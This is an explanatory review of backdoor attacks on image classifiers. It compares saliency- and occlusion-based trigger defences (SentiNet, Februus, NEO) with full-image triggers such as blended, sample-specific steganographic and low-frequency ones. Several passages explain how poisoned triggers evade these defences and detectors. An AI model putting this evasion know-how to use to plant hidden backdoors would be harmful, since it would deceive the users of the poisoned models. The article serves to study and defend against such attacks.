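# Full-image backdoor triggers and the limits of saliency-based localization

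## How do SentiNet, Februus and NEO find and remove a trigger?

An image classifier is a model, usually a neural network, that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants in the model so that it outputs a chosen class, called the target class, whenever a trigger is present. The trigger may be a pattern added to the picture or a transformation of the whole picture. On pictures without the trigger, a backdoored model performs about as well as a clean one. The risk arises mostly because many users pay a service to train their networks, or download a trained network from a public repository and adapt it.

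The best-known triggers are localized, occupying a small contiguous region, as a sticker does. Several defences rely on this, including SentiNet, Februus and NEO, which date from 2018 and 2019. They run alongside the deployed classifier, look for the region of each incoming picture where a trigger might sit, and cover or replace it. Full-image triggers alter pixels across most or all of the picture, and it is unclear what these defences should look for in that case. How they might fare against such a trigger depends on how they work.

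### A sticker on a stop sign

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) gives the standard example. They used Faster R-CNN, a network that finds and labels objects in photographs, and 8,612 pictures of US traffic signs in three classes: stop, speed limit and warning. To plant the backdoor, they copied some of the stop-sign pictures, pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note onto the sign in each copy, changed the label to speed limit, and added the copies to the training data.

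The finished network classified 90.3% of stop signs bearing the square as speed-limit signs. This is the attack success rate, the share of triggered images from other classes that the model assigns to the target class. Clean accuracy, the share of trigger-free images that the model classifies correctly, was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained without the backdoor, so a buyer who tested the model on held-out clean images would have had no reason to reject it. Small pictures of a bomb and a flower had slightly higher attack success rates, at 94.2% and 93.7%. The network also classified a photograph of a real stop sign with a Post-it note on it as a speed-limit sign, with 95% confidence.

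Gu and colleagues also found three groups of neurons in the network's last convolutional layer that fired only when the trigger was in the picture, while the other neurons responded as usual. A convolutional layer slides small learned filters across its input, so its output keeps a rough spatial layout of the scene. The activity of neurons that respond to the sticker should therefore show roughly where the sticker is. SentiNet and Februus both use this activity to locate triggers, with a tool that other researchers had built for a different purpose.

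### From a prediction to a heatmap

A saliency map is a heatmap that scores how much each region of an image contributed to a prediction. The relevant method here is *Grad-CAM*, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) proposed to explain the decisions of convolutional networks to people. It works without retraining or changing the network.

The computation starts from the feature maps of a late convolutional layer. Each feature map $A^k$ is a small grid of numbers that records how strongly the $k$-th filter responded at each position $(i,j)$. Let $y^c$ be the network's score for class $c$, taken just before the softmax step that turns scores into probabilities. Grad-CAM first gives every feature map a weight:

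$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

The derivative measures how much the class score would rise if the filter's response at that one position rose a little. Averaging over all $Z$ positions yields a single number for how much this filter matters to class $c$. The heatmap is then the weighted sum of the feature maps, with negative values set to zero:

$$L^c_{\text{Grad-CAM}} = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

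Selvaraju and colleagues chose the last convolutional layers because these offer the best compromise between high-level meaning and spatial detail; the fully connected layers that follow discard information about position. The ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero so that the map shows only evidence in favour of the class. Without it, the maps sometimes highlighted more than the class in question and located objects less well.

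Since $\alpha_k^c$ is one number for a whole feature map, all the spatial information in the heatmap comes from the feature maps, which are coarse. In the widely used VGG and AlexNet classifiers, the grid is 14 × 14, so each cell covers 16 × 16 pixels of a 224 × 224 input. A defender has to stretch this grid to the size of the image before using it, so the edge of the hot area will not follow the edge of a sticker.

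To draw a box around an object, Selvaraju and colleagues kept every part of the map above 15% of its peak value and boxed the largest connected piece. With VGG-16 on the ImageNet localization benchmark this gave an error of 56.51% for the top prediction. That was better than the alternatives they compared, the closest of which scored 57.20%, but it is hardly precise. (A wrong class counts as an error there as well, and VGG-16 got the class wrong 30.38% of the time.)

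The cut-off is relative to the map's peak, so every input whose map is not entirely zero yields a region above 15% of that peak, whether or not anyone has tampered with the picture. A Grad-CAM region therefore suggests where to look but is not evidence of an attack. A defence that uses it must either test the region, as SentiNet does, or accept that it will cut pieces out of clean pictures, as Februus does.

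### Testing the region on other pictures

Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018) designed *SentiNet* to detect what they call localized universal attacks, in which a malicious object fills a small contiguous part of the picture and works on any picture. Examples include backdoor stickers and adversarial patches, which are printed patterns that fool even a network nobody has tampered with. Such an object is useful to an attacker because it overrides whatever else is in the scene. SentiNet relies on the idea that this same property makes the object easy to recognise once it has been cut out.

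Suppose the classifier assigns class $y$ to a picture. SentiNet computes the Grad-CAM map for $y$ and keeps everything above 15% of the peak as a mask. This mask is often too large. In a face-recognition example from Chou and colleagues, it covered both the trigger and the face. To trim the mask, SentiNet first looks for other classes the picture might contain. An algorithm called selective search divides the picture into candidate segments by following edges and textures, the classifier labels each segment, and SentiNet keeps the $k$ most confident classes other than $y$. For ImageNet, whose pictures contain about 1.5 classes on average, $k$ is set to 2. SentiNet then computes a Grad-CAM mask for each of these classes and subtracts it from the first mask. If the subtraction works, it removes the face and leaves only the trigger. SentiNet also keeps the untrimmed mask as a possible trigger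 region.

SentiNet then tests the suspect region by pasting it onto clean images (100 in the experiments) and checking whether their predicted class changes to $y$. A trigger should change the prediction to $y$ for most of the images, whereas a piece cut from an ordinary object should do so for few.

There is an obvious confound. A large enough cut-out will upset the classifier simply by hiding what was underneath. SentiNet controls for this with a second round of pasting, in which the region keeps its shape but an inert pattern, such as random noise or a checkerboard, replaces its content. Writing $f$ for the classifier, $X$ for the clean images, $R$ for the suspect region, $P$ for its inert twin and $\oplus$ for pasting, the two measurements are:

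$$\text{Fooled} = \big|\{x \in X : f(x \oplus R) = y\}\big|, \qquad \text{AvgConf} = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X} \text{conf}(x \oplus P)$$

A small trigger changes the classifier's predictions on most test images when pasted onto them. A patch of noise of the same size hides so little of each image that the classifier stays confident, so the trigger scores high on both measures. A large harmless region may also change many predictions, but noise of that size lowers the classifier's average confidence.

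Each input thus becomes a point in a plane, with attacks towards the upper right. Chou and colleagues fit the decision boundary to clean data alone, because future attacks may look different from known ones. They divide the horizontal axis into intervals, take the highest clean points in each, and fit a curve to them by non-linear least squares. The clean points that still fall outside the curve set the tolerance, and SentiNet flags any input that lies farther outside the curve than this tolerance.

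The results depended on the model. The first was a VGG-16 face-recognition network with a trojan, a backdoor that the attacker adds by modifying the weights of an already trained model. A square in the bottom right corner made the network output the actor A.J. Buckley for 368 of 400 faces. SentiNet caught 365 of these attacks, or 99.2%, and with random noise as the inert pattern it raised one false alarm on 400 clean faces. On the backdoored sign detector from *BadNets*, with a yellow flower as the trigger, 134 of 145 attacks succeeded and SentiNet caught 114 of them, or 85.0%. It also flagged 19 of the 145 clean signs, or 13.1%, which would be a nuisance in real deployment. Chou and colleagues attribute the difference to the heatmap. The layer that feeds Grad-CAM has a 12 × 12 grid in the sign detector and a 16 × 16 grid in the face model, so the sign detector's masks include more of the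 surroundings and the transplanted pieces contain a mix of features. The slightly coarser grid seems to have been enough to hurt detection even though the trigger was an opaque, clearly visible sticker.

An attacker who knows about SentiNet might try to design a patch that fools the classifier and leaves no trace in the heatmap. SentiNet tested this by optimising adversarial patches for both goals at once, with various weightings. The goals conflicted, and even at the best weighting the patches achieved both only about 10% of the time. This is decent evidence that the heatmap reflects something real about why the attack works for small opaque patches, but the experiment didn't test other kinds of trigger.

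SentiNet is mainly a detection method. Chou and colleagues mention that the same mask could be used to blank out the trigger and recover the true label, but they evaluate only detection.

### Cutting the region out and repainting it

Detecting a trigger is of limited use to a car that is approaching a stop sign and must still act. *Februus* (Doan, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe, 2019) therefore removes the most influential region from every image, without trying to decide whether the image is malicious. It then paints in a plausible replacement and passes the result to the same, possibly backdoored, classifier.

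The removal step uses Grad-CAM for the predicted class, with the map rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A sensitivity parameter sets how much of the high-scoring area to remove, which must be enough to eliminate the trigger but still leave the classifier something to recognise. The defender sets the parameter once for each task, before deployment, by finding the largest removal that lowers accuracy on held-out pictures by less than 2%. The chosen values were 0.7 for CIFAR10 (small pictures of ten kinds of animal and vehicle) and for the face dataset VGGFace2, 0.8 for German traffic signs and 0.5 for Belgian ones. Because the defender has no trigger to test with, the setting depends on how much can be removed from clean pictures without losing much accuracy, and is unrelated to the size of the attacker's trigger.

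Februus fills the removed region with a box of neutral colour. If it stopped there, the hole alone could cost as much as 10% in accuracy. The second stage is therefore inpainting, which means filling the removed region with content generated from the rest of the image. The tool is a generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which a generator produces images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones, so that each improves by competing with the other. Doan and colleagues use two discriminators. One sees the whole picture and penalises repairs that do not fit the scene; the other sees only the repaired patch and penalises poor local detail. The generator $G$ also has to match the original pixels wherever the mask $M$ hid them:

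$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Generator}} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\| M \odot (G(x, M) - x) \big\|_2 + \gamma\,\big(\mathcal{L}_D^{\text{global}} + \mathcal{L}_D^{\text{local}}\big)$$

Here $\odot$ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication, so the first term counts errors only inside the hole, and $\gamma$ sets the weight of the discriminators' output. The holes have random sizes, shapes and positions during training because the trigger's location isn't known in advance. The images need no labels, which makes the training data easier to collect.

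For the main tests, Doan and colleagues backdoored four models by poisoning 10% of the training data. The triggers were a flower, a Post-it note and, for faces, items such as a tattoo or a flag on a shirt. All were small. The flower on CIFAR10 covered 8 × 8 pixels of a 32 × 32 picture, about 6% of the area, and the sticker on the Belgian signs covered about 2%.

| Dataset | Attack success before | Attack success after | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Accuracy on triggered images after |
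|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 100% | 0.25% | 90.79% | 90.18% | 90.08% |
| German signs | 100% | 0.00% | 96.78% | 95.13% | 96.64% |
| Belgian signs | 100% | 0.12% | 97.04% | 95.60% | 96.98% |
| VGGFace2 | 100% | 0.00% | 91.86% | 91.79% | 91.78% |

These results are very good. On the two sign datasets, triggered pictures are classified more accurately than clean ones after Februus processes them. This is probably because Grad-CAM highlights the sticker on a triggered picture, which can be removed without losing much of the sign. On a clean picture, it highlights the most informative part of the sign, which the GAN then has to reconstruct. The loss in accuracy is only about 1.5 percentage points, but it shows that Februus alters the picture's content when there is no localized trigger to find.

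The defence also worked against several variations, including two separate flag triggers for the same target and a trigger made of more than one piece, for which attack success after treatment was 0.32%. It was less effective when the backdoor responded only to certain source classes, such as the faces of 50 particular people. In that case, treatment lowered attack success from 97.95% to 15.24%, and Doan and colleagues note that lowering it further would have reduced accuracy.

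Februus is faster than SentiNet. It took at most 29.86 milliseconds per picture on a desktop graphics card, while Doan and colleagues report 23.3 seconds for SentiNet on the same task. Chou and colleagues report about 2.5 seconds for SentiNet, most of it spent on selective search, and concede that this could be impractical for autonomous driving.

### Searching without a heatmap

Grad-CAM requires access to the network's internals, so a customer who can only send pictures to a model and read off labels can't compute the gradients it needs. This customer can still find out which part of a picture matters with an older method, occlusion, which covers one part at a time and checks whether the answer changes. Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM's maps looked very similar to occlusion maps and took a tiny fraction of the computation. NEO, the system presented in *Model Agnostic Defence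 against Backdoor Attacks in Machine Learning* (Udeshi, Peng and colleagues, 2019), uses occlusion despite the extra computation because it treats the classifier as a black box.

NEO covers parts of the picture with a plain square called a trigger blocker. A yellow blocker would not hide a yellow sticker, so NEO sorts the picture's pixels into three colour clusters and gives the blocker the colour of the largest, assuming that a small trigger is unlikely to share the picture's dominant colour. It then places the blocker at random positions, up to 400 in the experiments, and records each position at which the predicted class changes. According to Udeshi and colleagues, about 100 random placements should on average be enough to cover a trigger almost completely if it takes up no more than 10% of the picture.

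When the blocker changes the prediction, it may have hidden a trigger, or it may have hidden the one part of a clean picture that identified it. NEO distinguishes these cases with a transplant test much like SentiNet's. Suppose the model classifies a picture as a 7, but as a 2 once the blocker is in place. NEO copies the pixels from under the blocker and pastes them, in the same position, onto clean pictures of 2s. If the model classifies enough of these as 7s, the pixels contain the trigger.

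The share of changed predictions NEO needs to confirm a trigger depends on how easily the model's predictions change without one. To measure this, Udeshi and colleagues cut a random piece from a clean picture, paste it onto a thousand others, count the changed predictions, and repeat this ten times. The threshold must be well above the resulting average. They chose 0.8 for a traffic-sign model, 0.475 for a face model and 0.9 for handwritten digits. After confirming the first trigger, NEO remembers its position and checks only that spot in later pictures. This saves a lot of computation, but it relies on the attacker always putting the trigger in the same place.

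In the main test, each model received a stream of 500 pictures, 50 of which carried a trigger. NEO found 38 of the 50 on the sign model (76%), 43 on the face model (86%) and all 50 on the digit model. Udeshi and colleagues report an average of about 88%, though the plain mean of the three rates is 87.3%. With only 50 attacks per model, a few more or fewer detections would change these rates noticeably. On the face model, the transplant check removed all 39 false alarms without losing a true detection. On the sign model, it cut false alarms from 15 to 8 but lost two true detections.

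NEO's repair was less complete than its detection results might suggest, at least on photographs. The sign model classified 92.14% of 547 clean stop signs correctly. Adding the yellow square to all of them cut this to 5.48%, and NEO raised it to 74.22%. NEO covers the trigger with a flat square of colour, which is a cruder patch than a GAN's repainting. On the digits, which sit on a plain background, accuracy returned to 100%.

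NEO's advertised processing time of 4.4 milliseconds per picture seems to be the best case. It matches a run in which the first triggered picture arrived early and 500 digits took 2.20 seconds in total. The sign model took 6,863 seconds under the same conditions, or nearly 14 seconds a picture, and 33,060 seconds when the first triggered picture arrived late. NEO has to repeat its random search on every picture it receives until it finds a trigger.

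NEO uses no gradients or saliency map, so any errors in Grad-CAM don't affect it. It still needs a removable region. A modest square, placed somewhere on the image, must hide enough of the trigger to switch the backdoor off while leaving enough of the picture to classify. The pixels under that square must also be able to set the backdoor off again when NEO pastes them somewhere else.

### What the authors leave out

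None of these authors claims to stop every kind of trigger, and they are fairly open about where their assumptions end.

Chou and colleagues exclude full-image perturbations from SentiNet's threat model because an attacker who can alter every pixel can put the hot spot anywhere. In one experiment, they spread optimised noise over an entire picture and produced a Grad-CAM map that looked identical to that of a picture with a real patch. When they confined the noise to one corner, the heatmap stayed near that corner, and SentiNet covers this case. They also say that malicious objects made for one particular picture, or split into disjoint pieces, may be a challenge, and leave both for further study.

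Large patches can also evade SentiNet within its threat model. In its evaluation, SentiNet still caught 98.5% of successful attacks when opaque adversarial patches covered about a quarter of the picture. To avoid false alarms on large harmless regions, SentiNet also tests an inert pattern of the same size as the suspected region. As a patch grows, however, this pattern hides more of the test images, which lowers the average confidence and moves the attack towards the region of the plane where harmless inputs lie. Making the patch partly transparent moves it further in that direction. Once the ratio of patch to picture exceeded about 0.35, Chou and colleagues could make the patch transparent enough to fall below the decision boundary while the attack still succeeded 90% of the time.

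Doan and colleagues limit Februus to a narrower set of triggers, those that could physically exist in a scene and work on any input. They exclude noise-like perturbations and "feature attacks", where the trigger is a general feature of the picture rather than a fixed patch of pixels. To try to mislead Grad-CAM, they did add one kind of full-image noise to pictures that already had a sticker. Noise strong enough to mislead it also made the model ignore the sticker, so the attack failed. This suggests Februus can handle stickers with added noise, but the test doesn't show whether it can handle a model that an attacker trained to respond to the full-image change itself.

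Large opaque triggers cause problems for Februus at the repainting step. Doan and colleagues tested this on the German traffic signs by gradually enlarging the Post-it note. Accuracy began to fall once the note covered more than 14% of the picture, and at 25% it was down to 80.61%, from over 96% with the small note. Attack success at that size was still only 1.93%, so Februus had found and removed the trigger, but its GAN could not reliably reconstruct a quarter of the sign. Doan and colleagues respond that anyone looking at the sign would notice a sticker this large, which is a fair argument for triggers that are stickers.

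NEO's search makes sense only for localized triggers, which Udeshi and colleagues define as those that fit inside a square covering less than a set percentage of the picture. Transparency alone had little effect on detection. When they made a small trigger 50% transparent, NEO still detected it in all of the digit pictures and in 86% of those from CIFAR10. However, their comparison of defences lists "distributed triggers" as NEO's weakness. Among the threats to the validity of their results, they say that NEO is not designed for such triggers, and they cite work on data poisoning that Xinyun Chen and colleagues published in 2017, two years before NEO appeared.

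## How do blended, sample-specific and low-frequency triggers spread over an image?

The data-poisoning work that Udeshi and colleagues cite when describing NEO's limits includes an early full-image trigger, made by faintly mixing a second picture into the first. Other researchers have since used a hidden message or a slow ripple of light and dark as the trigger. Subtracting the clean image from the triggered image, pixel by pixel, gives the residual. For all three triggers, the residual is non-zero almost everywhere, whereas a sticker's residual is zero outside one small patch.

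### Mixing in a second picture

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, call their method blended injection. The attacker chooses a pattern $t$ of the same size as the picture $x$, and a blend ratio $a$ between 0 and 1. Each pixel of the triggered picture is then a weighted average of the two:

$$x' = (1-a)\,x + a\,t$$

Suppose a pixel $x$ has a brightness of 100 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, the pattern $t$ has 200 at the same spot, and the blending weight $a$ is 0.2. The new value $x'$ is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 200 = 120, so the residual is 20. In general the residual is $x' - x = a(t - x)$, so every pixel where the picture and the pattern differ carries some of the trigger. If the pattern is random noise and $a$ is 0.2, only about 2% of the colour values stay the same after rounding. The trigger therefore has no edge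 for a defender to draw a box around. It also doesn't cover any of the picture, since 80% of the original is still present at every pixel, so cutting out part of the trigger also cuts out that part of the picture.

The residual varies slightly from picture to picture. Where the pattern has a value of 200, a pixel of 100 rises by 20, but a pixel of 250 falls by 10. The residual consists of a constant part, $at$, and a slight fading of the original picture, $-ax$. Only the constant part is common to all triggered pictures, so the classifier can learn to associate it with the target class.

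Chen and colleagues tested the attack on a face-recognition network called DeepID, using about 600,000 video frames of 1,283 people. They used two patterns, a Hello Kitty cartoon and random noise, and counted an attack as successful only if the network gave the target person a probability above 0.85. With 115 poisoned training pictures that had the noise blended in at a ratio of 0.2, the attack succeeded 97.43% of the time when the test pictures had a ratio of 0.5. The success rate fell to 53.74% at a test ratio of 0.2 and to 1.83% at 0.1. The poisoned network's accuracy on clean faces was 97.82%, compared with 97.83% for a network trained without poison.

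The network had learned to respond to the particular pattern rather than to any overlay. When Chen and colleagues blended in a different pattern, the attack success rate was 0%, and when they gave the network the original pattern with no face behind it, it always predicted the target person. The steep fall in the success rate at lower blending ratios also shows that the backdoor needs a certain amount of the pattern, although no single pixel needs to change much.

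Chen and colleagues point out that blending requires the attacker to change the entire image during both training and use, which is hard when the picture comes straight from someone else's camera. A person at a security gate can wear glasses but can't lay a cartoon over the whole frame, so Chen and colleagues went on to use glasses as a trigger. Doan and colleagues' decision to limit Februus to physical triggers therefore makes sense for a camera at a door. It is harder to justify for a service that accepts image files, because the sender controls every pixel.

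### Hiding a message in each picture

Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside something innocuous, such as a photograph. *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses it to create a trigger that differs from picture to picture. The attack is usually called ISSBA.

ISSBA trains two networks together. An encoder takes an image and a short string of characters and produces an altered image, and a decoder tries to read the string back from it. Training penalises both visible differences between the two images and mistakes in the recovered string. The encoder therefore has to change the image enough for the decoder to recover the string, but not so much that a person would notice.

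Once training is over, the attacker needs only the encoder. The attacker chooses one string, uses the encoder to hide it in some of the training pictures, and gives these pictures the target label. The victim then trains a classifier on the data as usual. To activate the backdoor, the attacker hides the same string in a new picture with the same encoder.

Although the string is fixed, the residual is not, because the encoder computes it from the picture and the string together. The same message might produce one set of changes in a photograph of a dog and another in a photograph of a bridge. Li and colleagues make this their formal definition. If $G(x)$ is the poisoned version of picture $x$, and $T(G(x))$ is the trigger it contains, an attack is sample-specific when

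$$T(G(x_i)) \neq T(G(x_j)) \quad \text{for all } x_i \neq x_j$$

The ISSBA experiments used two sets of 224 × 224 images: a 200-class subset of ImageNet with 100,000 training images, and 38,000 images of 100 celebrities from the MS-Celeb-1M face dataset. The classifier was ResNet-18, a common convolutional network, and 10% of the training images were poisoned.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy, no backdoor | Clean accuracy, ISSBA | Attack success, ISSBA |
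|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet subset | 85.8% | 85.5% | 99.5% |
| MS-Celeb-1M subset | 97.3% | 96.5% | 100% |

The attack was almost as effective on a second architecture, VGG-16, with success rates of 98.6% and 100%. Networks can evidently learn a trigger that differs in every picture almost as easily as a fixed white square.

The triggered pictures look natural, but by one measure ISSBA alters a picture nearly as much as a solid white square does. Li and colleagues report the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a logarithmic score that rises as two pictures become more alike. ISSBA scored 27.2 on ImageNet, which corresponds to a root-mean-square change of about 11 on the scale from 0 to 255. The opaque 20 × 20 square scored 25.6, or a change of about 13. The square changes only 0.8% of the picture, whereas ISSBA spreads its change across all of it.

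The same comparison includes a misleadingly named "Blended Attack". Li and colleagues blended a 20 × 20 square into the bottom right corner at 10% opacity and left the rest of the image unchanged. This trigger is faint but localized, so their results for it, including those against defences, are not evidence about the full-image blending that Chen and colleagues proposed.

### What the sample-specific residuals have in common

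A classifier can't memorise a separate trigger for every possible image, so the residuals must share something it can detect. Li and colleagues say the classifier learns to map the hidden string to the target class, and several of their experiments help show how far this is true.

In the most direct experiment, Li and colleagues took the residual the encoder had made for one test picture and added it to another. If the backdoor responded to a fixed pattern of pixels, this should have worked as well as before. On ImageNet, attack success dropped from 99.5% to 23.3%, so most of these residuals work only on the picture they were made for. On the face dataset it barely dropped, from 100% to 98.1%, so ISSBA's triggers there are almost interchangeable in practice, even though they are sample-specific by the formal definition. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because facial features are similar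 from one person to the next, and they leave the matter to future work. Aligning and cropping the faces before resizing them probably contributed, because the encoder then received much the same layout each time and may have produced much the same residual.

Li and colleagues also used the encoder on photographs from Microsoft COCO, a dataset the classifier had never seen, and on pure random noise. Attack success was at least 99.9% in every case. Running a picture through the encoder is therefore enough to trigger the backdoor, even if the picture contains no familiar object. An encoder trained on faces also worked for poisoning the ImageNet classifier, and one trained on ImageNet worked for poisoning the face classifier, with success rates above 99% in both cases.

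These results could mean that the classifier has learned the string, or that it responds to some general mark the encoder leaves on every picture, whatever the message. All of these tests use the same string, so a test with a different one would help distinguish the two explanations. In either case, the common element is hard for a defender to use because it lies in the relation between the residual and the picture and has no fixed shape or position.

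### Changing one wave changes every pixel

The third trigger is easier to understand if one thinks of a picture as a sum of waves instead of a grid of pixels. The discrete cosine transform, or DCT, converts one description into the other, and JPEG compression relies on it. For a row of eight pixels $x_0, \dots, x_7$, the waves add up as follows:

$$x_n = \sum_{k=0}^{7} c_k \cos\!\left(\frac{(2n+1)\,k\,\pi}{16}\right)$$

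The coefficient $c_k$ sets how much of wave $k$ the row contains (with the usual scaling factors folded in). The first wave, $k=0$, is flat, so its coefficient sets the average brightness. The second, $k=1$, falls slowly from one end of the row to the other. Each later wave oscillates faster, up to $k=7$, which changes sign at every pixel. Low frequencies describe gradual shading, and high frequencies describe edges and fine texture.

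Take a plain grey row in which every pixel is 100. Its first coefficient is 100 and the other seven are zero. Raising the second coefficient from 0 to 10 gives this:

| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second wave | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.20 | −0.20 | −0.56 | −0.83 | −0.98 |
| Before | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| After | 110 | 108 | 106 | 102 | 98 | 94 | 92 | 90 |

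Changing one coefficient has altered all eight pixels. Changing any of the other seven would do the same, because none of the eight waves is zero at any pixel. Whole pictures work in the same way, with each two-dimensional wave formed by multiplying a horizontal wave by a vertical one. In a 32 × 32 picture, changing any one of the 1,024 coefficients in a colour channel changes every pixel in that channel, except where the change is too small to survive rounding. *Invisible Backdoor Attacks Using Data Poisoning in the Frequency Domain* (2022), which builds its trigger by resetting the strength of selected frequencies, notes that such triggers overlap the whole image.

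Changing a single pixel also alters all eight coefficients, because every wave is non-zero at every pixel. A small sticker is therefore spread out in frequency, even though it is compact in the picture. SentiNet, Februus and NEO all look for something compact in the picture, whereas a single-wave trigger is compact in frequency and spread over the picture.

Frequencies may also help explain what ISSBA's residuals share. *Rethinking CNN's Generalization to Backdoor Attack from Frequency Domain* finds that convolutional networks generalise to new triggered pictures by memorising how the trigger's changes are distributed across frequencies. Two residuals can differ at every pixel and still have a similar mix of high and low frequencies. If the finding holds for ISSBA, a classifier could recognise its triggers by that mix.

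### The traces that earlier triggers leave

Most of the content of a natural photograph is in the low frequencies, because colours tend to change gradually and sharp edges take up little of the picture. In *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021) tested whether triggers change this by adding eight existing triggers to pictures and comparing the average DCT with that of clean ones. They used 10,000 small pictures from CIFAR10 and 1,000 larger photographs of faces from PubFig, though a few triggers suited only one of the two datasets. The triggers included a white square, a watermark, the Hello Kitty blend and noise-like changes too faint to see. All of them added strong high-frequency content, and the same happened with pictures of German and Chinese traffic signs.

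Triggers contain high frequencies for different reasons. A sticker covers a small area, so its content spreads across all frequencies, including high ones. Invisible noise is mostly high-frequency. Some triggers use facial features made by a GAN, the kind of image generator that Februus uses for repainting. GANs leave high-frequency marks when they enlarge a small internal representation into a full-size picture.

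For the blended trigger, Zeng and colleagues suggest that combining two unrelated pictures makes neighbouring pixels differ more. This can't be the whole explanation, because the DCT is linear. A blend's coefficients are the weighted average of the two pictures' coefficients, so blending two ordinary photographs shouldn't create high frequencies that neither of them had. The high frequencies more likely come from the sharp outlines of the Hello Kitty cartoon. If so, a softer pattern would add less high-frequency content.

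Zeng and colleagues then used these traces to build a detector, a separate classifier that takes the DCT of a picture and labels it clean or triggered. It needs no access to the model under attack and no examples of real triggers. They trained it on clean pictures and on copies damaged with a white rectangle, a coloured rectangle, random noise, a shadow, or a faint copy of another picture. Real triggers appeared only in the test, where half of the pictures had one. The detector for small pictures was a network with six convolutional layers, while a linear model was enough for larger pictures of faces.

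| | CIFAR10 | German signs | PubFig faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| White square detected | 90.50% | 92.55% | 96.94% |
| Hello Kitty blend detected | 96.30% | 99.43% | 100% |
| Invisible noise detected | 99.99% | 100% | not tested |
| Clean pictures flagged | 2.3% | 12.1% | 1.4% |

The detection rate averaged 98.5% across all triggers and datasets. On ordinary pixels, the same method detected only 30.90% of the blended images in CIFAR10 and 1.38% of those with a white square. This strongly supports the claim that the traces are real and that the DCT makes them much easier to find.

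The last row of the table is inferred from the overall accuracy that Zeng and colleagues report and their statement that half of each test set was clean. They describe the detector as accurate "without sacrificing much of the clean samples". That is fair for CIFAR10 and the faces, but on the traffic signs the detector flags about one clean picture in eight, roughly as often as SentiNet did on US signs.

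The detector also depends on clean training images similar to those it will be used on. When Zeng and colleagues trained it on CIFAR10 and tested it on German signs, it still caught nearly all the triggers, but overall accuracy dropped to about 68%, which means it flagged more than 60% of the clean signs. Further training on 100 clean signs and 100 damaged ones raised accuracy to around 90% for most triggers, but the detection rate for the blended trigger fell from 96.18% to 45.67%. Zeng and colleagues attribute this fall to the difference between the two datasets, and it did not recur when they adapted the detector to Chinese signs. Still, it suggests that the blended trigger's trace is less dependable than the others.

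The detector uses the spectrum of the whole image and does not locate the trigger. This is an advantage against full-image triggers, because no region has to stand out for the detector to work. But a defender who wants to recover the correct label needs another method to remove the trigger.

### A trigger without the traces

A trigger made only of low frequencies should leave nothing for such a detector to find. Zeng and colleagues first tried passing ordinary patterns through a low-pass filter, which keeps gradual changes and removes sudden ones. These triggers worked poorly, with an average attack success of 75.54%, and clean accuracy on CIFAR10 fell from a baseline of 85.50% to 76.29%. They did better by optimising a pattern against a trained classifier while keeping it smooth. Wu, Chen and colleagues, in *Supplementary Material of “BackdoorBench”*, describe the result as a universal adversarial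 perturbation with its high-frequency artefacts filtered out. A universal adversarial perturbation is a single pattern that causes a classifier to mislabel most of the images it is added to.

With 10% of the training data poisoned, the smooth trigger achieved an attack success rate of 97.25% on CIFAR10 and 97.86% on the German signs. Clean accuracy was 84.54% and 97.42%, compared with 85.50% and 97.45% without the backdoor. The network learned the trigger unusually quickly on CIFAR10, where attack success reached about 95% within the first pass through the training data, while accuracy on the training set was still below 30%. Convolutional networks can evidently learn smooth patterns, and this trigger seems to have been easier to learn than the classes.

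The smooth trigger made the detector much less effective. On the German signs, the original detector caught 55.31% of the triggered pictures, and rejecting these lowered attack success only to 40.97%. Zeng and colleagues also tried Meta Neural Analysis, which inspects a trained model to estimate whether it has a backdoor. Its AUC was 0.0776, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. After they included smooth triggers in its training, the AUC rose to 0.694, which is still far from reliable.

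Retraining helped the picture detector more. On the German signs, adding examples of the smooth trigger raised its detection rate to 85.53% and cut attack success to 13.27%. On CIFAR10, attack success fell to 19.72%. The results depended heavily on the training examples. A detector trained on one simple filtered pattern recognised that pattern with 95.67% accuracy but missed other filtered patterns and the optimised trigger. When trained on the optimised trigger instead, it caught 89.37% of filtered patterns it had not seen. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to pictures with the optimised trigger lying closest to clean pictures in the detector's internal representation, so a boundary that separates these two groups will tend to separate the easier cases too.

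This result is useful for defenders, but the only unseen triggers in the test were the weak, filtered ones. Unlike the original detector, which needed no knowledge of the attack, the retrained one had already trained on the strong trigger it caught. It might not do as well against a smooth pattern that someone else had optimised separately.

### Coverage, visibility and variation

People often describe full-image triggers as invisible, and invisible triggers as sample-specific, but these are separate properties. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, likewise classify attacks by type of trigger and, separately, by whether the trigger depends on the input. The triggers in this section, together with the faint corner square from the ISSBA experiments, combine the three properties in different ways:

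| Trigger | Covers the image? | Hard for a person to see? | Varies from image to image? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blended cartoon, ratio 0.2 | Yes | No | No, the pattern is fixed |
| Blended noise, ratio 0.2 | Yes | Yes | No, the pattern is fixed |
| ISSBA | Yes | Yes | Yes, though barely on aligned faces |
| Smooth low-frequency trigger | Yes | Disputed | No, the pattern is fixed |
| Corner square at 10% opacity | No | Partly | No |

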